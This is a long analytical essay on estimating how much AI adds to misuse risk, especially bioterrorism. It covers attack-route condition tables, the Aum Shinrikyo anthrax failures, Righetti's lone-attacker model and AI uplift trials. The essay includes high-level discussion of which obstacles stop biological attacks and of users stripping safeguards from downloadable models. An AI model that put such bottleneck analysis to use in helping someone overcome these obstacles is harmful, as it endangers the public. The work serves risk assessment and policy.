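- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI models. It runs from typing prompts into an existing chatbot to altering a model's weights and, at the top, inventing new methods.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the actor already knows about the relevant field.
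- **Organizational capacity** runs from a lone individual or a tiny cluster to an institution with a hundred or more members.
- **Operational infrastructure** runs from publicly available resources to large permanent facilities.
- **Financial capacity** runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from less than a day to more than six months.

Zhang's survey of twelve AI developers' safety policies shows why something like this is needed. One developer, Magic, describes an attacker with three months, $1 million worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other developers refer to "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors without saying what those actors have, and three describe no biological, chemical or cyber attacker.

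Zhang separates infrastructure, which an actor already has, from money, which can buy more of it. This is close to the difference between a condition that is met and one that could be met. He also distinguishes infrastructure that an actor owns from infrastructure that somebody else can take away. For example, a graduate student with a key to the university laboratory may lose access to it next month.

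One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalized graduate researcher who has training in microbiology, access to a shared laboratory and several months to work, but is alone and has less than $1,000. Zhang suggests that tests aimed at this person should concentrate on planning rather than retrieving facts, which the researcher already knows. The example also shows how easily the tiers can be misapplied. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, but describes someone who has little experience beyond ordinary consumer chatbots and so belongs in the first tier.

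The profile leaves out motive and the target's defences, and it is too general to show whether an actor has a specific item the route requires.

### Marking the conditions

With the list complete, the assessor gives each condition one of four marks:

- **Met:** the actor has it on the stated date.
- **Obtainable:** the actor lacks it, but the assessor can name steps by which the actor could get it in time to use it.
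- **Blocked:** there is positive evidence that the actor lacks it and cannot get it within the period.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not settle which of the other marks is right.

A route is open if every condition is met or obtainable, provided that the actor can get all the obtainable ones together. It is closed if one condition is blocked. Otherwise it is undecided. A route with nine conditions met and one unknown is undecided, not 90 per cent possible. An assessor who wants a probability needs an estimate for each step, which is a separate job from marking the table.

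One open route is enough to make the harm causally possible, so closing every route on the list rules the harm out only if the list is complete.

### Conditions that matter on one route only

In "Causes and Conditions" (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were enough to start a fire. It was not sufficient by itself, because the set also included flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down instead.

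Mackie called this an **INUS condition**, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. "Necessary" here means necessary to that set. Without the short circuit, the other conditions in its set would not have started the fire.

Most of the conditions in a misuse table are like this. Suppose that a propaganda campaign needs a motive (*a*), convincing accounts (*b*) and a supply of text, which can come either from an AI model (*m*) or from hired writers (*w*). If these are the only routes, then

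$$H \text{ is possible} \iff (a \land b \land m) \lor (a \land b \land w)$$

Only the first route requires the AI model, so if the developer withdraws it, the campaign is still possible for anyone who can pay writers. Both routes require convincing accounts, so a platform that keeps the campaign from getting any would block both. The "if and only if" is correct only when there is no third route. If the campaigners could persuade real users to post under their own names, blocking the convincing accounts would not stop them.

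Mackie's account improves the list in two other ways. It excludes unnecessary conditions: if the remaining conditions would still be enough without a given one, that one doesn't belong on that route. It also counts absences as conditions, like the missing sprinkler. A fraudulent payment may require that nobody telephones to check it, and an assessor who lists only the fraudster's skills and tools will miss this.

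Misuse differs from Mackie's fire example in that his sets of conditions guarantee their result, while an attacker may meet every condition on the list and still fail through bad luck.

### Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attacks

Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attacks of 1993 are a good case for the method because the cult had much of what people usually worry about. It had thousands of members, owned about two dozen properties in Japan and pursued biological weapons on and off for several years. Zhang estimates that its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, which puts it in his highest financial tier.

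The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarizes the first edition and the wider evidence. The table applies the four marks to the facts in Bleek's summary.

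| Condition | Mark for 1993 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Met | After a humiliating election defeat in 1990, the cult turned from surviving an apocalypse to starting one |
| Money | Met | It had millions of dollars and was willing to spend them on weapons |
| Staff | Met | About a dozen senior members committed crimes in person, and followers helped to staff the production sites |
| No interference by police | Met | Police took samples after neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 sarin attack |
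| A sample of the bacterium | Met | A sympathizer provided access to a vaccine strain after the programme restarted in 1992 |
| A strain able to cause disease | Blocked | An attempted theft apparently failed, and making the vaccine strain lethal was almost certainly beyond the members' abilities |
| Practical skill with bacteria | Unknown (lacking, perhaps obtainable) | The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, but lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria |
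| Production of effective material | Unknown (lacking, perhaps obtainable) | The cult made 10 to 20 tonnes of unpurified liquid in crude equipment |
| Effective dispersal | Unknown (lacking, perhaps obtainable) | Its homemade sprayer worked badly |

The cult had the motive, money and staff, but lacked a virulent strain, laboratory skill, and adequate means of production and dispersal. Bleek thinks the missing strain is the most plausible reason nobody fell ill. He also calls the failure "over determined", meaning other obstacles would probably have stopped the attack even if the cult had had a virulent strain.

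The lack of casualties is good evidence about the strain but poor evidence about the last two rows, because harmless material will hurt nobody however well someone makes and spreads it. For those rows we have to rely on witnesses' accounts of the equipment, which make it fairly clear that the cult lacked what it needed. It is much less clear whether a group with that much money could have hired or trained someone competent, so we entered "unknown" in the table rather than "blocked". If a supporter had given the cult a virulent strain, the route would have changed from closed to undecided.

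The table's one "blocked" entry also depends on the cult's own choices. The cult apparently never tried to get a dangerous strain from a legitimate culture collection, presumably because it feared that investigators could later trace the material. The entry is therefore right for this cult, with that fear, in that year. Marking another group as blocked would require separate evidence.

Bleek expects that members working with a virulent strain would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. By Mackie's test, protective measures need a row on this route only if the resulting illnesses would have stopped the attack, and a cult willing to lose a few members might have carried on.

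The cult worked on chemical weapons at the same time and eventually relied on them instead, largely because bench skill matters so much in growing bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that anyone growing bacteria needs "a hands-on feel" for it, whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. If *H* is "deaths from anthrax in Tokyo in 1993", the only route the cult tried was closed, but if *H* is "a deadly attack on Tokyo by 1995", it also had open the route it eventually took, which was to use sarin on the underground.

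### Common errors

An assessor who copies the historical route will write rows such as "a truck with a sprayer on the back". The truck was only the Aum cult's way of spreading material, and the condition is that the attacker has some way to spread it. When the rows list details of one case, the assessor should ask what each item was for and what else could have served that purpose. Otherwise they may conclude that a group without a truck is harmless, or that every group will fail for the same reasons as Aum. Bleek attributes the cult's problems as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

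Zhang notes a similar problem with the best-known frameworks for analysing cyberattacks, which are based on what attackers have already done and so are less suited to harms that nobody has yet attempted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes one developer for lacking a procedure to find new routes to harm before it releases a model. A new feature can create such a route, so an assessor needs to look for routes that nobody has used yet.

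People easily forget insiders because they tend to imagine an attacker who starts outside and has to get in. They make this mistake when every row about materials or access lists the checks a stranger would face, and nobody has asked who is already past them. Labels can add to the problem. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the current version of the Shanghai framework, gives the threat source for misuse as "external malicious actors", which a hasty reader could take to exclude a disgruntled laboratory technician. Zhang mentions insiders, but only as one example of people with privileged access to infrastructure.

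Aum's vaccine strain seems to have come from someone with that kind of access. Danzig and his colleagues suspect a contact at the university where the head of the programme had studied, because the cult's samples closely matched a strain held there. This is speculation, and other writers have suggested a clerical error, sabotage or a trial run. But an assessor in 1992 who considered only purchase and theft might well have wrongly marked the sample "blocked".

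Whether a condition is met can also change over time. If a table has no dates, or the same old date in every row, its author has probably overlooked this. Late in 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum Shinrikyo expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities. It restarted the programs in 1992. The condition "production facilities" would have been met at the start of 1990, unmet in 1991 and met again in 1993.

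With AI, a condition may become permanently unblocked. Suppose an assessor marks "a model willing to help" as blocked because the only capable system runs on its developer's computers and refuses dangerous requests. Once a model of similar ability is available for download, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. On that estimate, the assessor should expect the mark to go out of date within about a year.

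To mark a condition as "blocked", the assessor needs to know what prevents the actor from meeting it, such as a supplier who checks every order or a skill that takes longer to learn than the actor has. If the only evidence is a lack of known cases, the mark should be "unknown", because cases can go unnoticed and attempts are rare. In 1990 Aum sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and the authorities did not notice. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread anthrax or any other aerosolized biological weapon, so a lack of successes could reflect a lack of attempts.

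The last error is to count a condition as met because an AI model can describe it. A sign of this error is that the evidence for a row about skill, materials or equipment is a chatbot transcript or a benchmark score. A good description may be enough to meet the condition "has instructions", but it doesn't supply materials, and it is weak evidence that the reader could do the work. Members of Aum said they planned to make their vaccine strain lethal by "genetic engineering", and scientists had already published relevant research, but Bleek judges that the work was almost certainly beyond the group. The usual remedy is to split a row called "know-how" into two, one for instructions and one for practical skill. A transcript can then support marking the first as met, but the second needs evidence that this actor, or someone very like them, has done comparable work.

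## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

A table of conditions can show that a route to an attack is open, but the attack may still be very unlikely. An assessor needs probabilities to compare the attack with other dangers or to estimate how much an AI system adds to the risk. These probabilities should cover the whole route, in line with the advice of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review that found little evidence at the time for popular fears about AI and biology.

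### Multiplying the conditions

The simplest method starts with the number of actors who have the motive to try in a given year, *N*, and multiplies it by the probability of each further condition:

$$\text{expected successes a year} = N \times P(C_1) \times P(C_2 \mid C_1) \times P(C_3 \mid C_1, C_2) \times \cdots$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second probability is the chance that an actor who meets condition 1 also meets condition 2.

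In an invented example, ten actors a year want to carry out an attack. Each has a 0.02 chance of being capable of it. A capable actor has a 0.2 chance of getting the materials, then a 0.3 chance of staying undetected, then a 0.1 chance of succeeding.

$$10 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.0012$$

This is about one success in 830 years. A yearly rate this low is very nearly the probability of at least one success in a given year, so we can call it a yearly risk of 0.12 per cent.

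Suppose that an AI system raises each actor's chance of being capable from 0.02 to 0.10 and changes nothing else. The result is 0.006 successes a year, or about one every 170 years, and the AI system accounts for 0.0048 of that annual figure. If nobody can get the materials, the result is zero with or without the AI system, even though the system raises each actor's chance of being capable by eight percentage points.

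Better checks by suppliers of the materials can also offset the increase from the AI system. If these checks cut the chance of getting the materials from 0.2 to 0.04, the total falls back to 0.0012, even though the actors keep their new capability. The AI system still adds to the risk, because the total would be 0.00024 with the same checks and no AI system. The difference is 0.00096, a fifth of what the system added before the checks improved.

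This subtraction gives the marginal risk, leaving aside the size of the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the comparison central to the debate about openly released models by asking what such models add to existing technologies. The answer depends on which other technologies are available in the comparison world. Suppose two companies release equally helpful systems, and either one alone would raise the total from 0.0012 to 0.006. If we remove one company's system, actors use the other and the total stays at 0.006, so each company can truthfully say its system has a marginal risk of zero. If we remove both, the total falls by 0.0048. An assessor advising one company may reasonably assume the other's system stays available, but a government that could regulate both should estimate the effect of removing both.

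We estimate expected harm by multiplying the expected number of successful attacks by the average harm per success. Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which events occur at random at some average rate and the loss varies from event to event. With this model, we can distinguish between risks that have the same expected harm. Six attacks a year that each kill 1,000 people and one attack every thousand years that kills six million both average 6,000 deaths a year. In the second case, nearly every year passes without a death, so we learn almost nothing about the rate from a decade without an attack.

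### Why average actors mislead

The ten actors in the example were all alike. Suppose instead that nine are people working alone, each with a 0.01 chance of being capable and a 0.125 chance of getting the materials, and the tenth is an organized group whose chances are 0.11 and 0.875. The averages across all ten are still 0.02 and 0.2, but the result is different:

$$(9 \times 0.01 \times 0.125 + 1 \times 0.11 \times 0.875) \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0032$$

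This is about 2.7 times the earlier figure, and the well-supplied group accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. The formula still holds, but the probability of getting the materials *given* capability is about 0.54, not 0.2, because a capable actor is the well-supplied group more than half the time.

Calculating from averages can overstate or understate how much the AI system adds to the risk. If the system raises each lone actor's capability to 0.10 and does nothing for the group, it adds 0.0030 successes a year. A calculation from averages gives 0.0049, which is too high because most of the people the system helps still cannot get the materials. If the system only doubles the group's capability, from 0.11 to 0.22, it adds nearly as much, 0.0029, but the same calculation gives 0.0007. A trial that recruits only novices could find a large effect in the first case but would miss the effect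 in the second.

Splitting a route into many steps can also make the estimate misleading. An assessor who knows nothing about any of ten steps might assign each a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives about a one in a thousand chance of success, which implies that the attack will almost certainly fail, even though the assessor only meant "I don't know" at each step. At 0.8 for each step, which may be just as defensible, the chance of success is about one in nine. Pessimistic guesses compound as well. Doubling each of four probabilities multiplies the result by sixteen.

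Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how this can happen with real data. He takes a laboratory procedure with 14 difficult steps, applies a 3 per cent error rate borrowed from surgery to each step, and gets a 65 per cent chance of completing them all. He adds that this estimate is biased downwards, because someone who has completed ten steps without a mistake is probably good at the work and so less likely than average to fail the eleventh.

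One remedy is to compare the product of the step probabilities with how often whole attempts succeed. When Righetti estimates the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, he first assumes four steps, each with a 30 per cent failure rate, which gives a success rate of about 25 per cent. He then checks a database of attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents succeeded, or 21 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of what he wants to know, and the database probably misses many failures, but a product of 1 per cent would have suggested a mistake.

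### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Capability tests can show that an AI system lets many more amateurs make a virus, but not how much more likely this makes an epidemic. Righetti, who works at the research organization GovAI, built his model to estimate that increase. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

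The model multiplies six inputs: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates the first four separately for three groups. The arrows show what changes in his main AI scenario.

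| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% or 33% | 26% or 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

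For all three groups, Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20 per cent and the deaths at about 2.5 million. He labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his method and results show that the numbers are success rates. His tables are also inconsistent, giving the rate for the two less expert groups as either 26 or 33 per cent, and his text at one point gives it as 50 per cent.

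Statistics on degrees and wealth give a fair idea of how many people have a given level of education and money, but the evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. An earlier panel of 12 experts put the chance of success at 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people, while a larger survey implied about 11 per cent for PhDs. Righetti settles on 20 per cent. The chance is hard to estimate partly because it depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. Forecasters expected most successes by graduates to come from the few who last a year or more, so an AI system would have to help people within the first three to six months to make a large difference.

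The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti counts about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million people a year. A comparison with plots against American presidents suggests 0.1. Some of the forecasters he surveyed gave figures as high as 100, which he considers unreasonable.

The model implies that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could make a virus and get past the practical obstacles, but almost none of them want to. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4), and the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year (range 146 to 35,000).

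The main scenario assumes two results from future trials. In one, access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. In the other, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. Righetti adds his own judgement that the same AI system would double the success rate of PhDs, and that twice as many people in the other two groups would try once they knew their chances had improved. He leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged. Better plans should raise it, but graduates who needed AI to complete the laboratory work would be less able than the few who could do so without it, and he assumes that these two effects cancel out.

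The number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold to 1.05 per cent (range 0.15 to 12.75). The chance rises less than the number of people because most of the newcomers belong to groups that are unlikely to try. In the baseline, PhDs are a small minority of capable people but account for most of the yearly chance of an attack, much like the organized group among the ten actors. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (range about 1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year.

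These figures assume no safeguards. They also leave out states, larger groups and other weapons, so they do not cover everything such an AI system might add to biological risk.

The central figures are medians from a simulation that draws its inputs from ranges many thousands of times. Marginal risk depends on expected harm, which is a mean, and a few very bad outcomes can raise a mean far above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, which fits the published range fairly well, the mean is about four times the median. That ratio would apply to both the baseline and the scenario, so the sevenfold increase would hardly change, but the number of added deaths would be several times larger.

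Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) to replace his inputs with their own. With the AI system, their median yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These results appear broadly similar to his, but the reviewers had read his draft before answering, which may have drawn them towards his numbers. They also disagreed a great deal with one another, and for some inputs two reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These medians need not be consistent with each other, because each is taken separately from six answers, but it would be unwise to quote either increase as what "the experts" think. The summary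 on GovAI's website gives another set of figures, an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 deaths a year.

### People with the skill and people with the intent

The baseline in Righetti's model is low mainly because the small group of people who know how to cause a catastrophe of this kind barely overlaps with the small group who want to. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has made this point more generally. On his view, the world has been relying on this lucky separation, and AI could end it by giving the skill to people who already have the intent, even if no expert comes to want a catastrophe.

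In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 100,000 have the skill for an attack and 1,000 want to carry one out. If skill and intent are unrelated, we would expect one person to have both. If AI then gives the skill to another million people at random, we would expect that number to rise to about eleven, even though almost none of the newly skilled people want to carry out an attack.

How much risk AI adds depends on how skill and intent were related beforehand. Long training might put off people who are violent or unstable, or give them a career they do not want to lose. Fewer people would then have had both skill and intent than chance would predict, and AI would remove a protection we hadn't noticed. But training might also lead some people to consider an attack. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, was an anthrax researcher, and Righetti assumes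 that PhDs in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates. If he is right, some of the people with intent already have the skill, and helping novices adds proportionately less risk.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that lack of skill is the main thing stopping people who intend harm. If they could not get materials or would soon be caught, AI could give them the skill and an attack would still be as difficult as before. His argument is therefore strongest for harms where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle.

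### Whether easier means create motive

By changing what people can do, AI may also change how many want to do it. Righetti reports that several of the experts he interviewed expected people to be more willing to try something when they think it will work. Someone who expects to spend a year on a 1 per cent chance of success will probably give up the idea or choose a bomb instead, but might go ahead if it took three months and the chance was 20 per cent.

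Because the inputs multiply, a small change in motive can matter a lot. In the first invented example, AI raised the yearly total from 0.0012 to 0.006. If it also raised the number of motivated actors from ten to twenty, the total would be 0.012, ten times the original figure. Righetti finds the same pattern for science graduates. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

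An uplift trial cannot measure this effect because its participants are volunteers doing a task the researchers assigned. History is not much help either. The September 11 attacks show that terrorists sometimes take up a method nobody has used before, though al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted that a plot of such scale and complexity would work. COVID-19 showed the world what a new virus could do, but research that Righetti cites suggests it has not made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS. Both groups have members and supporters to lose, however, and lone attackers may think differently.

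People's motive depends on how easy they *believe* the attack to be. A chatbot that gives confident but useless encouragement could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. This could even reduce the total harm, if someone who would have built a working bomb spends a year failing to grow a virus instead. So *N* is not fixed for each weapon, and an assessor who counts the new attempts on one route should subtract any that would otherwise have been made on another.

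### Asking forecasters for the answer

Another approach is to ask informed people for the final probability instead of calculating it by multiplication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change if AI systems reached various levels of capability, or if governments and companies took various precautions.

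The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done this by April 2025, though most participants had not expected it until after 2030.

The difference of 1.2 percentage points between the survey's two forecasts measures how much the test result would change the experts' estimate of the yearly risk, so it doesn't show how much risk o3 added. The lower forecast, 0.3 per cent, was for the real 2028 and already included whatever AI progress the experts expected by then. The higher forecast assumed that AI had achieved the test result, and to an expert who thought that result was many years away, its early arrival would also be evidence that AI in general is moving quickly and that other dangerous capabilities will arrive early too. The experts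 also misjudged how soon the capability would arrive. They could still be right about its consequences, but the error is a reason not to treat their median as a measurement.

The same arithmetic applies to precautions as to checks on materials. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also guarded against users trying to get around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought that action on conditions other than skill could offset nearly all of the risk added by a very large rise in skill.

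A later survey connects trial results to risk more directly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters about a randomized trial of AI help for laboratory novices, before and after its results came out. The trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI, though the median forecaster had expected a large one. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 did not change their forecast.

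Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. This fivefold difference in success roughly doubled the median forecast, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The smaller increase makes sense because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and better novices would have little effect on accidents in professional laboratories. If attacks by novices made up a quarter of the total risk, for instance, a fivefold rise in those attacks would double the total. Righetti's increase is much steeper because his model contains only lone attackers, whom this kind of AI help would affect most.

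### From test scores to expected harm

AI companies cannot run a survey every time they finish a model, so they commit in advance to extra precautions if a system crosses some threshold. They define these thresholds differently. In cybersecurity, for example, Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much additional harm a system would cause, while OpenAI's concerns what the system can do, so the same system might cross only one of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating such rules into a common unit, expected harm per year, so that outsiders can compare and check them.

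For each route to harm *j*, they multiply the yearly number of attempts (*N*), the probability of success (*P*) and the average harm of a success (*h*). They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left(N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}\right)$$

AI may let criminals launch more attacks, succeed more often or do more damage each time. In the main cyber calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and, on some routes, the success rate, while the damage per success stays the same.

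The assessor chooses a few representative scenarios, builds a model of each, picks tests whose scores should track one of the model's inputs, and decides what input value each score indicates. Anterola and colleagues use results from a test in which an AI agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They get the chance of success by multiplying conditional probabilities, one for each phase. For a phase where either of two methods would do, they calculate the chance that at least one works. If an attacker could get in by tricking an employee, with probability 0.3, or through a software flaw, with probability 0.2, and the two are independent, that chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

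The method is easiest to misuse when converting scores to probabilities. An agent that completes 16 of 32 steps in every run scores 50 per cent but never completes an attack. The chance of completing a long chain is also very sensitive to the agent's reliability at each step. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step would complete all 32 in about 19 per cent of runs, and one with a 98 per cent chance would do so in about 52 per cent. A gain of three percentage points on a test of single steps could therefore correspond to almost three times as many completed attacks, at least on a network without active defenders.

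The last part of the method adjusts for who can use the system. Public access through the developer's own servers has a multiplier of 1. Access limited to approved customers has a lower multiplier, and a downloadable model, whose safeguards users can remove, may have a higher one. The same test score can therefore be tolerable under one form of release but not under another, which a threshold based only on capability cannot account for.

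Anterola and colleagues say that the success rates, numbers of attacks and multipliers in their cyber model are their own illustrative guesses. They also ignore correlations between stages and use the same probabilities for every type of attacker, which could produce the same error as averaging the nine lone actors with the group. The baseline is uncertain too. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The Californian and New York laws that they use as a benchmark treat $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. The two amounts measure different things, but a billion-dollar effect of AI would be too small to detect by comparing total losses from one year to the next, so the assessor has to estimate the change on each route directly.

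Anterola and colleagues judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a minimum threshold, so they give no number and use the formula only to identify which evidence is missing.

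## Biological misuse: knowledge, bench skill, materials and intent

Researchers know much more about some conditions for a biological attack than others. They have repeatedly tested whether AI helps people write plans and answer questions about biology. Laboratory tests are rarer, and most have been very small. For materials and intent, assessors have to rely mostly on computer tests of suppliers' checks and on the short history of attempted attacks.

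Some of the relevant evidence is also secret, including key evidence about malicious actors and the technical problems that hold them back (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The public results could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### Planning an attack

RAND (2024) ran a planning exercise with 45 people whose knowledge of biology and language models varied. It found no significant difference between the scores of teams with and without a model, and concluded that the models' troubling answers generally matched what anyone could find online. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. The result therefore applies to 2023 models with their safeguards on, and a group with an unrestricted 2023 model might have done better.

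OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, run at about the same time, with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Some participants received a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

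Developers report larger effects from later models. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as those who had only the internet. The result was one reason Anthropic put the model in a stricter safety class. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

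Anthropic has since tested people with doctorates in biology. On a written task about reconstructing a virus, those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that experts using the model averaged 64 per cent of the available marks, against 37 per cent for experts without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

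A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work, since one serious mistake can still make it fail. Anthropic also ran these trials on its own models and used different tasks from RAND and OpenAI, so the differences between their results don't reliably measure progress. Even so, a company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its own product is. We can reasonably conclude that AI now helps people write better plans, and that RAND's finding no longer holds for the best models.

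### Answering hard questions

Zhang and colleagues examined knowledge more closely. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months, these ten answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 knew how to program, and each typically did one long computer task. With AI, participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Without AI, they could search the web.

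Across eight sets of tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times "more accurate", which is easy to misread because the figure is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The novices with AI still got more than four in five questions wrong, although many of the questions were demanding and gave credit only for picking out every true statement in a list.

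One set, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on two of the other three sets that had expert scores. The conditions favoured these novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, whereas the novices had ample time.

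AI did not help on a long virology task, where the group without it scored 58.2 per cent and the group with it scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI gave no advantage because they had given both groups the scientific paper on which the task was based. They can't be sure, because they also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help. If they are right, much of AI's help to a novice is finding and explaining the right source.

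On several sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In molecular biology, for instance, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The novices were discarding good answers or failing to ask for them, so users could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better.

Almost nine in ten of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues infer that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a model could reasonably answer a test question about virology and still refuse to help make a weapon. The researchers also suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support this for expertise that someone can write down. But every task took place on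 a computer, so the study did not test whether the participants could have done the work with their hands.

### Working at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of hands-on skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus.

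Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The filters that normally block dangerous biological requests were off. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask knowledgeable friends for help.

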